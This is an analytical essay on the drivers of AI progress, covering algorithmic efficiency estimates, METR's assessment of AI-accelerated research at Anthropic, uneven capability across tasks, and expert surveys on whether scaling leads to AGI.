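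A review in Epoch AI's newsletter collects estimates of how fast this efficiency grows for pre-training. Their error ranges span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some researchers pick a score and track the least compute any model needed to reach it. This leaves only a handful of models per trend line and has produced figures as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model of compute, ability and time. An earlier paper by the review's author used this second method and assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

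OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on MMLU than the company's earlier GPT-3, with the same training compute. Matching that score with older methods would have taken far more compute, which implies a two- to fivefold efficiency gain each year. Based on all this evidence, the author guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

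That range is too wide to settle who gets the credit. Suppose training compute triples each year:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of growth from efficiency (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 times | 39% |
| 10 times | 30 times | 68% |
| 50 times | 150 times | 78% |

Better methods might account for well under half of progress or for more than three-quarters of it.

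The word "methods" also covers data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from cleaner, more carefully chosen and increasingly synthetic text. Training a model to imitate a stronger one can also save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, although the teacher had to be trained first. Better data is plausible as the main cause, but it may not account for the whole gain, since some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text and still found very fast progress.

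### Methods that pay off only at scale

Some innovations help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied its advantage by about 2.6.

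A straight extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP, with other improvements included, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold since the LSTM. Nearly all of it comes from the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. The other changes the study examined added little and helped small and large models about equally.

If this is right, the contributions of compute and methods can't be separated neatly. An old method helps more as training runs get larger, and the estimates count the added benefit as new algorithmic progress. Some of this measured progress would therefore stop if training compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

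The evidence is thin, though. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 relies on extending the lines by five powers of ten. The trouble with extrapolating from small models in 2020 is a reason for caution here. The theory also doesn't easily explain the past year or so, when models improved a lot without much growth in training compute. The author thinks better data explains that period more easily.

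### Small models that beat large ones

In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relation between a model's size and its ability is breaking down. New small models keep outperforming older ones many times their size.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on their leaderboard data. They marked every model with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model released up to that date. They then estimated how the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model changed from the start to the end of their data. On the hardest MATH problems, it rose from 3 to 94 per cent, which strongly supports Hooker. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent, and larger models kept a clear lead. Small models can apparently learn to reason through competition problems, but more parameters still help on tests of knowledge because they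 can store more of it.

Hooker's comparison sets a new small model against an old large one, so it measures how fast methods improve. Testing whether size still helps requires giving both models the new methods. Zhang and colleagues' estimates point to a continuing benefit. Over the period, the effect of a proportional increase in size on the log-odds of the attainable score grew from 0.25 to 0.76 in mathematics and from zero to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro.

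A model with few parameters may still have taken a lot of compute to train. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, which has more than five times as many parameters. Some of the small models that beat large ones are therefore the result of scaling up training data.

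Hooker's argument is more convincing as advice about what to buy. A customer with a fixed task may do better to wait a year for a small model than to pay for a large one now. But a laboratory trying to build the best possible model has reason to use an efficiency gain to build a better large model, particularly if the gain grows with scale.

### Inside Anthropic

Public data can't show how much AI speeds up AI research, because the laboratories keep their newest models and spending records private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's private records. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

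Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

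The result depends on which models go into the calculation:

| Calculation | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026, and no outsider can test them. Thezvi says that from the public models alone, one could still argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

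According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. A company can improve faster by copying known methods than by discovering new ones, so the 1.9 figure is a poor guide to the pace of the whole field.

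METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so it can't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI help accounts for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, but calls this very uncertain. Taken literally, that estimate means the index would be rising about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help, instead of 1.9 times. METR also thinks that other factors contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterwards.

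In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave this estimate little weight because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions.

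METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further if AI takes over more of the research. METR's finding of no major bottlenecks covers only the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this finding and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

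Readers can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

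### Faster progress at a higher price

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano accept that AI progress has sped up but attribute much of this to rising inputs. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, laboratories' research spending has been growing at an increasing rate, and each unit of progress has become more expensive. If a company triples its research budget and progress doubles, each unit of progress costs 1.5 times as much as before. Imas and Garicano also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam notes that their analysis doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

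Other critics made a similar point about METR's report. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some objected to the missing evidence, and others observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

METR's finding about compute does not fully answer this because it covers only the compute used for training. A laboratory also pays for experiments, staff and data, and any of these could have grown faster. The two explanations also overlap, because when Anthropic runs thousands of AI assistants, its accounts record the cost as research spending, while METR would credit what they achieve to AI. Separating the two would require a yearly record of the company's spending on each input, including the compute its AI assistants used, which the public report doesn't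 provide.

The answer matters for Anthropic's own rules, which set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its share-sale filing, days before METR published, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR thinks growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, progress could double from that rate and still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

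AI help could also compound, since better models speed up the research that produces better models. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculates how strongly each step in this loop feeds the next. She roughly estimates that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating on its own, though it seems to be getting stronger. She also allows that AI may get better at research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work.

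In simulations by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, acceleration sustained itself without additional chips or researchers 49 per cent of the time. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI systems come to produce more research from the same compute.

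## Why progress is uneven across tasks

A single score such as the ECI can rise steadily while the tasks behind it improve at very different rates. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, got only about half of them right. Both results appear in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field summarized in R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

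### Peaks and gaps

The index compares models with people on several tests. The human scores for GPQA and PaperArena come from experts.

| Test | Best AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, very hard science questions | 93% | 81.2% |
| ClockBench | 50.1% | 90.1% |
| PaperArena, a research benchmark | 38.8% | 83.5% |

On average, the best models outscore human chemists on a chemistry test, but they score under 20 per cent on ReplicationBench, which tests whether they can replicate astrophysics papers.

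By November 2026, AI mathematics had gone far beyond olympiads. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter thezvi, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In the same issue, Zvi still finds AIs remarkably bad at writing.

Models can also fail at tasks very similar to ones they do well. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The company Opper asked 53 models the question once each, and 42 said to walk.

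The usual word for this pattern is "jagged". Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, after a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and the economist Joshua Gans took it from him for *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). "Sawtooth" means the same thing because a chart of a model's scores by task looks like the edge of a saw.

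Progress on a single task is also uneven over time. Scores often stay near zero for several generations of models, climb steeply within one or two, and then level off near the maximum. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in late 2024, the best model solved about 2 per cent of its problems. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* describes the surprise when OpenAI announced, a little over a month later, that o3 had solved 25 per cent. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had expected the hardest problems to remain beyond AI for several years. MMLU scores are already near the top of the curve, only a few points below the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions.

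### How uneven parts make a smooth total

Suppose that success at each of three tasks follows an S-curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − m)))

Here p is the success rate, x is the number of tenfold increases in compute, and m is the midpoint, the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time. The three curves are equally steep, but their midpoints are 1, 2 and 3.

| Tenfold increases in compute | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
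|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

From step 1 to step 2, the average rises by 33 points, but task C gains less than two. Someone who tested only task C would think progress had stopped. From step 2 to step 3, the average rises by another 33 points, but task A barely improves because the model already succeeds at it nearly every time.

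The average rises smoothly because the midpoints are evenly spaced. If all three were at step 2, the average would jump from 2 to 98 per cent between steps 1 and 3. It flattens at the end because the test has no task D, not because the model has reached a limit. Real indexes cover many more tasks, so individual jumps are less visible in the average, but their designers still choose which tasks count.

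A good forecast of a model's overall loss can be useless for predicting its individual capabilities. OpenAI's loss series shows its base models improving, but the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### OpenAI's research tasks

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) tracks how often OpenAI's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The tasks are work that OpenAI's staff wanted done anyway. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

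Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The next table combines OpenAI's summary with further figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows mix broad categories with narrower jobs.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
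|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users (inference code) | 25% |

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the iXBT article, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field. This overall score was rising at an ordinary pace while the agents succeeded three times as often at some kinds of work as at others.

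OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Researchers may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would raise the success rate even if the models hadn't improved. But by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and people who delegate that much probably also hand over messier work, which would lower the success rate.

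METR found a similar divide in November 2026, when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments but kept improving on tasks with clear answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

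### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

Naam used OpenAI's and Google's own data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasters infer time horizons of roughly nine and six hours from ECI scores, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's 16-minute figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for errors in the agents' tools.

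Some of this gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the field may need only a tenth of that time. Naam accepts this but says the gaps he reports are much larger than tenfold. Even after a full tenfold correction, benchmark horizons would be three to four times too long.

The benchmark horizons are also uncertain. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis without treating the human times as exact. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer, which would widen Naam's gap. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

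Another part of the gap is real. METR's original tasks were self-contained and had clear goals. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that their goals can change midway, and that colleagues may disagree about whether they were done well.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real tasks would only delay the progress that the forecasts predict. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the time horizon on real tasks followed METR's trend of doubling every four months, it would reach today's benchmark horizon in about 20 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap grew between June and October. This claim is based only on OpenAI's data, because Google published figures for just one period.

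It also depends on the choice of 80 per cent. As a rough check, suppose that OpenAI's two groups of tasks take three and six hours, and fit a curve in which each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. That gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

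The length of real task that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubles about every five months, not far from METR's figure of four months. At an 80 per cent success rate, it doubles about every year and a half. The 80 per cent figures could be well off because they extend the curve to much shorter tasks than the ones it was fitted to, though the October figure is close to Naam's estimate.

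The two rows diverge because task length mattered less in October than in March. Each doubling of length cut the odds of success by half in March but by only 37 per cent in October. Success can fall this slowly with length when the tasks mix easy and hard kinds of work. If agents failed a quarter of tasks regardless of length, they could never reach 80 per cent overall, even if they completed all the others. For mixed work, the 80 per cent horizon mostly measures performance on the kinds of task at which models are worst.

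The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, sides with Naam against a critic who extrapolated from benchmarks. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which supports the critic, but this finding relies mainly on a benchmark index, so it can't be used to rebut an objection to benchmarks.

Naam's figures are also weak evidence of how useful the agents are. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. In another survey, the median staff member would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time can be worth having if its user can spot the failures quickly.

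### Checks and examples

The most common explanation for uneven progress is that only some tasks can be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, as in mathematics and code. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis fits this explanation because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. METR's results also fit, because no program can check whether a new evaluation is useful.

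Models still do badly at some tasks that are easy to check. A program can generate any number of clock faces along with the correct times, yet the best model misread half the clocks in ClockBench. WeirdML, whose tasks are also scored by a program, was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. At OpenAI, agents did worst at inference code, which engineers can run and time, and much better at communication, which is hard to score automatically. The OpenAI comparison is imperfect because tasks in the two categories may differ in length, and because a researcher can use a decent summary but not code that almost works.

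A program that checks answers is useful only if someone builds the practice tasks and the model sometimes succeeds at them. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel therefore puts more weight on training examples than on checkers. He thinks developers have recently improved models mainly by widening the range of good training data, and that models haven't become much better at learning from each example. He counts reinforcement learning as one way of producing such data.

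Much of the remaining data comes from people. Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies want specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write exemplary market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. On this account, whether a model is good at a skill depends on whether someone has paid for the data to teach it yet.

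Patel cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but the answers don't reveal its architecture or training tricks. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if those tricks drove most of the progress. The argument is suggestive, but competitors can also learn from published research and from staff who change jobs.

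Biology offers some evidence that suitable data and design can matter more than model size. R&D World reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one nearly 200 times larger.

Pre-training includes a huge amount of good writing, so a shortage of examples can't explain why models write poor prose. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Zvi quotes, still finds it very hard to get them to write well. In her tests on detective fiction, they wrote better when asked to predict the next scene of an existing book than when asked to write one. This suggests that pre-training taught them more about good prose than they show when a user asks for it. The cause is probably that post-training lacks a reliable way to reward good writing. However, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, whom Zvi also quotes, calls Google's Gemini Neon great at writing.

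Models seem to struggle with reading clocks and writing prose for different reasons. Developers could check clock readings automatically but may not have bothered to train models on them. They have plenty of examples of good prose, but no reliable way to grade the prose a model writes.

### How far learning carries over

Gaps in the training material would matter much less if models could learn a new skill from a few examples or work it out from related skills. People do this well. Patel compares the sample efficiency of people and models, meaning how much data each needs to learn.

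A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 to more than a million times as many. This ratio overstates the difference in one respect, because a model learns medicine, law and dozens of programming languages from its tokens, which is more than any person learns. Comparisons of single skills are fairer. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least a thousand times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years of experience count as practice.

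One objection is that evolution did our pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained model in so little space. He thinks evolution produced good learning rules, and that each brain still has to learn from its own experience. If he is right, better training methods could close much of the gap even if larger models can't.

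Another objection is that people also learn from what they see and touch, and counting this sensory input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel doubts that it explains the difference, because people who are blind or deaf from birth receive far less of it and are generally just as intelligent.

The most technical objection is that larger models learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so perhaps developers only need to make them 20 times larger. He answers with the Chinchilla law, which predicts loss by adding separate terms for model size and data. Even an infinitely large model would eliminate only the size term, which he estimates would reduce the data needed about tenfold. The corrected formula gives a similar result, with such a model needing about 190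 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, a little under a seventh of the 1.4 trillion that Chinchilla used.

This is a good argument against relying on size alone to match human learning, but a weaker one about new skills, because the formula describes models trained from scratch to predict general text. The number of examples a large, fully trained model needs to learn, say, a new accounting system is a different quantity and could fall much faster as models grow.

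Direct evidence on how well skills transfer is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed their models' scores in code and science. Li and colleagues found that, in six open models answering the car-wash question, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car. The models had apparently learned that people walk short distances and applied this even though the car had to be at the car wash. An article in IBM's online magazine, Think, attributed the errors partly to ambiguity in the question.

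Within mathematics, however, what a model learns carries over to problems far from those it trained on. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so whatever Claude contributed to it must have come from applying what it knew to an unsolved problem.

Poor sample efficiency matters least for common work, because a developer can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of sessions. It matters more in jobs that regularly involve problems nobody could have prepared for, which Patel says include software engineering. Such a job can look almost fully automated on a benchmark even though it still needs a person every day.

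### Gans's bridge

Gans offers a mathematical account of why gaps could survive as models grow. He places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answers at scattered points and has to estimate the ones in between. The right answer drifts at random along the line, so the estimates are less reliable further from a known point. For a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is:

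σ² = a × b / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length.

Gans imagines a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that weights every gap equally makes a model look more reliable than its users find it.

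He treats scaling as adding supports. Doubling them shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The whole bridge is safer, but the long spans are still four times the length of the short ones, and a walker still spends 80 per cent of the time on them. In his model, scaling reduces errors everywhere but leaves their pattern unchanged.

The same bridge shows how steady improvement can produce sudden gains. Suppose a user can accept spans of up to 3 metres. At first, only the fifth of the bridge with 2-metre spans is usable. Doubling the supports doesn't increase that share, because the long spans are still 4 metres. Doubling the supports again cuts those spans to 2 metres, and the rest of the bridge becomes usable all at once.

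Users who know which tasks a model does reliably do better, since they can use it for those and avoid the rest. Gans argues that giving people this information can therefore make a model worth using before it is good enough to trust blindly. Learning it by trial and error is slow when there are many kinds of task.

Gans's other paper on the subject, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, applies the idea to companies. A company gets worse results than a benchmark suggests when the tasks it needs most often are the ones the model handles worst. For example, a model that succeeds at one task 90 per cent of the time and at another 50 per cent scores 70 per cent on a benchmark that weights them equally. A company that needs the harder task four times out of five will get a success rate of 58 per cent. Gans wants developers to publish results by type of task, as OpenAI now does for its own research,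 so that customers can work out their own average.

The theory shows that persistent gaps and steady scaling are compatible, but it is not evidence that models work this way. Gans assumes that new knowledge lands at random, but developers choose where to add it. If they concentrate on the longest spans, progress becomes more even as models grow. If they follow their customers, the busiest spans keep gaining knowledge and the others gain little. Gans also assumes that a system can only estimate between points it already knows, so the theory can't show whether real models generalise better than that.

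### A ceiling or a lack of effort

Almost every explanation so far is compatible with further scaling. Unevenness would be evidence of a ceiling only if a gap remained after developers had seriously tried to close it.

Some gaps are easy to close once someone decides to, because they come from missing features and have no bearing on what training can achieve. A TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds, and it reported a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Altman said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer, and that fixing this might take another year.

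A better experiment would be to train a model on a million drawn clock faces, then test it on photographs of real clocks and on other dials, such as pressure gauges. If the model read only the drawings well, the extra training would have taught it a very narrow skill. If it also read the gauges well, that would suggest models originally failed at clocks because developers hadn't trained them for the task.

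Research judgment is the gap that matters most for forecasts, and laboratories have strong reasons to work on it. OpenAI's researchers say that agents still lack research taste and produce work that needs close review. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pre-training researchers credited people with all of the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

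These are a few people's recollections of two models released about two months apart, so they are weak evidence of a trend. They are some evidence that models can contribute to this kind of work. METR's failed evaluation designs are a useful baseline because METR can give later models the same task and see whether its staff find any of the designs useful.

A lack of effort by developers can excuse any failure, so that explanation needs a test. One test is how many expert examples each generation of models needs to learn an unfamiliar job. If the number falls, learning is carrying over better, and the gaps should close faster than developers can list them. If it stays the same, scaling can still add skills one at a time, but only those that someone has thought of and paid for. That result would leave the modest form of the belief in scaling intact but weaken the strong form, because so much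 intellectual work consists of problems that nobody foresaw.

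## Why people who train models are more confident than outsiders

Leaders of the main laboratories, including Pachocki, Vinyals and, more cautiously, Amodei, have kept saying that training still works. All three work for companies that sell AI, and their remarks don't show what the average laboratory researcher believes. The evidence about outsiders is better because several organisations have surveyed them.

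### What the surveys found

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a panel report on the future of the field. 76 per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at practically all intellectual work.

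Journalists changed the question when they reported the result. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows it to language models, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the question itself as being about language models. This narrowing does little harm, since anyone who doubts all current approaches must also doubt language models. "Dead end" distorts the result more, because a method can fall short of AGI and still improve for many years.

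Most respondents (67 per cent) were mainly academics, while 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about 20 per cent were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied AI, and 36 per cent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. At similar rates, the 76 per cent would be between 110 and 200 people. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, about half a year after the first reasoning models came out.

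The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from three groups: the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists; superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments; and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the institute asked them when a model would reach an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so each answer implies a rate of growth. The last column is calculated using the middle of the year named.

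| Group | Median answer | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 11 months |
| Experts | 2030 | 21 months |
| Public | 2037 | 4.6 years |

The public is far more sceptical than the experts, and the experts are more sceptical than the superforecasters. Superforecasters as a group have neither a financial interest in AI nor secret knowledge about it, so those two things can't fully explain confidence in AI. People can apparently also become confident by studying the public record.

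The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, almost three years before their forecast of mid-2030. They may have expected progress to slow, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon.

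The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039. Together, these figures imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The definition is strict, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

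The question is about what the panel will agree on, which is slightly different from whether AGI will exist. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error in its account of an earlier one, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal explained the error in detail.

The Stanford AI100 report gives the judgement of a 12-person panel rather than survey results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel expects the next phase of progress to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, also sat on AAAI's 24-member panel, so the two reports are not fully independent.

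Neither survey isolates the people who train the largest models. AAAI's 19 per cent covers corporate research of every kind, and LEAP groups industry leaders with economists. The surveys show that many AI researchers doubt scaling will lead to AGI and that the public expects slower progress than experts do, but they don't measure how much more confident laboratory staff are than professors who study the same models.

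### Critics who helped build the field

Some of the best-known critics of scaling, such as LeCun and Sutskever, come from the industry. Hooker, another critic, sat on the AI100 panel with Peter Norvig, whom AAAI lists as affiliated with Google. The leaks of late 2024 came from inside the labs, and some sceptics of METR's Anthropic report work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Outsiders can also be more confident than a company is in public. For example, Cotra is more confident than Anthropic has been in public about whether the company has crossed its own threshold for accelerated progress.

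A researcher's field may therefore matter as much as their employer. AAAI's respondents come from all over AI, including fields that language models have changed less than they have changed programming. Of those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75 per cent agreed that embodiment (having a physical body that acts in the world) is important for the future of AI research. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit rules and logic. Someone who holds either view has reason to doubt that larger language models will be enough.

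Academics are also cautious because of their field's history. AAAI's panel recalls several "winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. Many machine-learning researchers used to avoid the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the field learned not to speculate about the future. That habit protects researchers from hype but also makes them slow to predict a large change.

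### Different questions, and a real disagreement

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate the question of whether more compute will bring useful gains from the question of whether it will lead to AGI. A researcher might think that each of the next five tenfold increases in compute has a 90 per cent chance of bringing useful gains, provided the previous one did. The chance that all five do is then 59 per cent. If the researcher also thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that such gains would add up to AGI without a fundamentally new method, the chance of reaching AGI this way is 24 per cent. This researcher would tell a colleague that scaling works and would also tell AAAI that it is unlikely to produce AGI.

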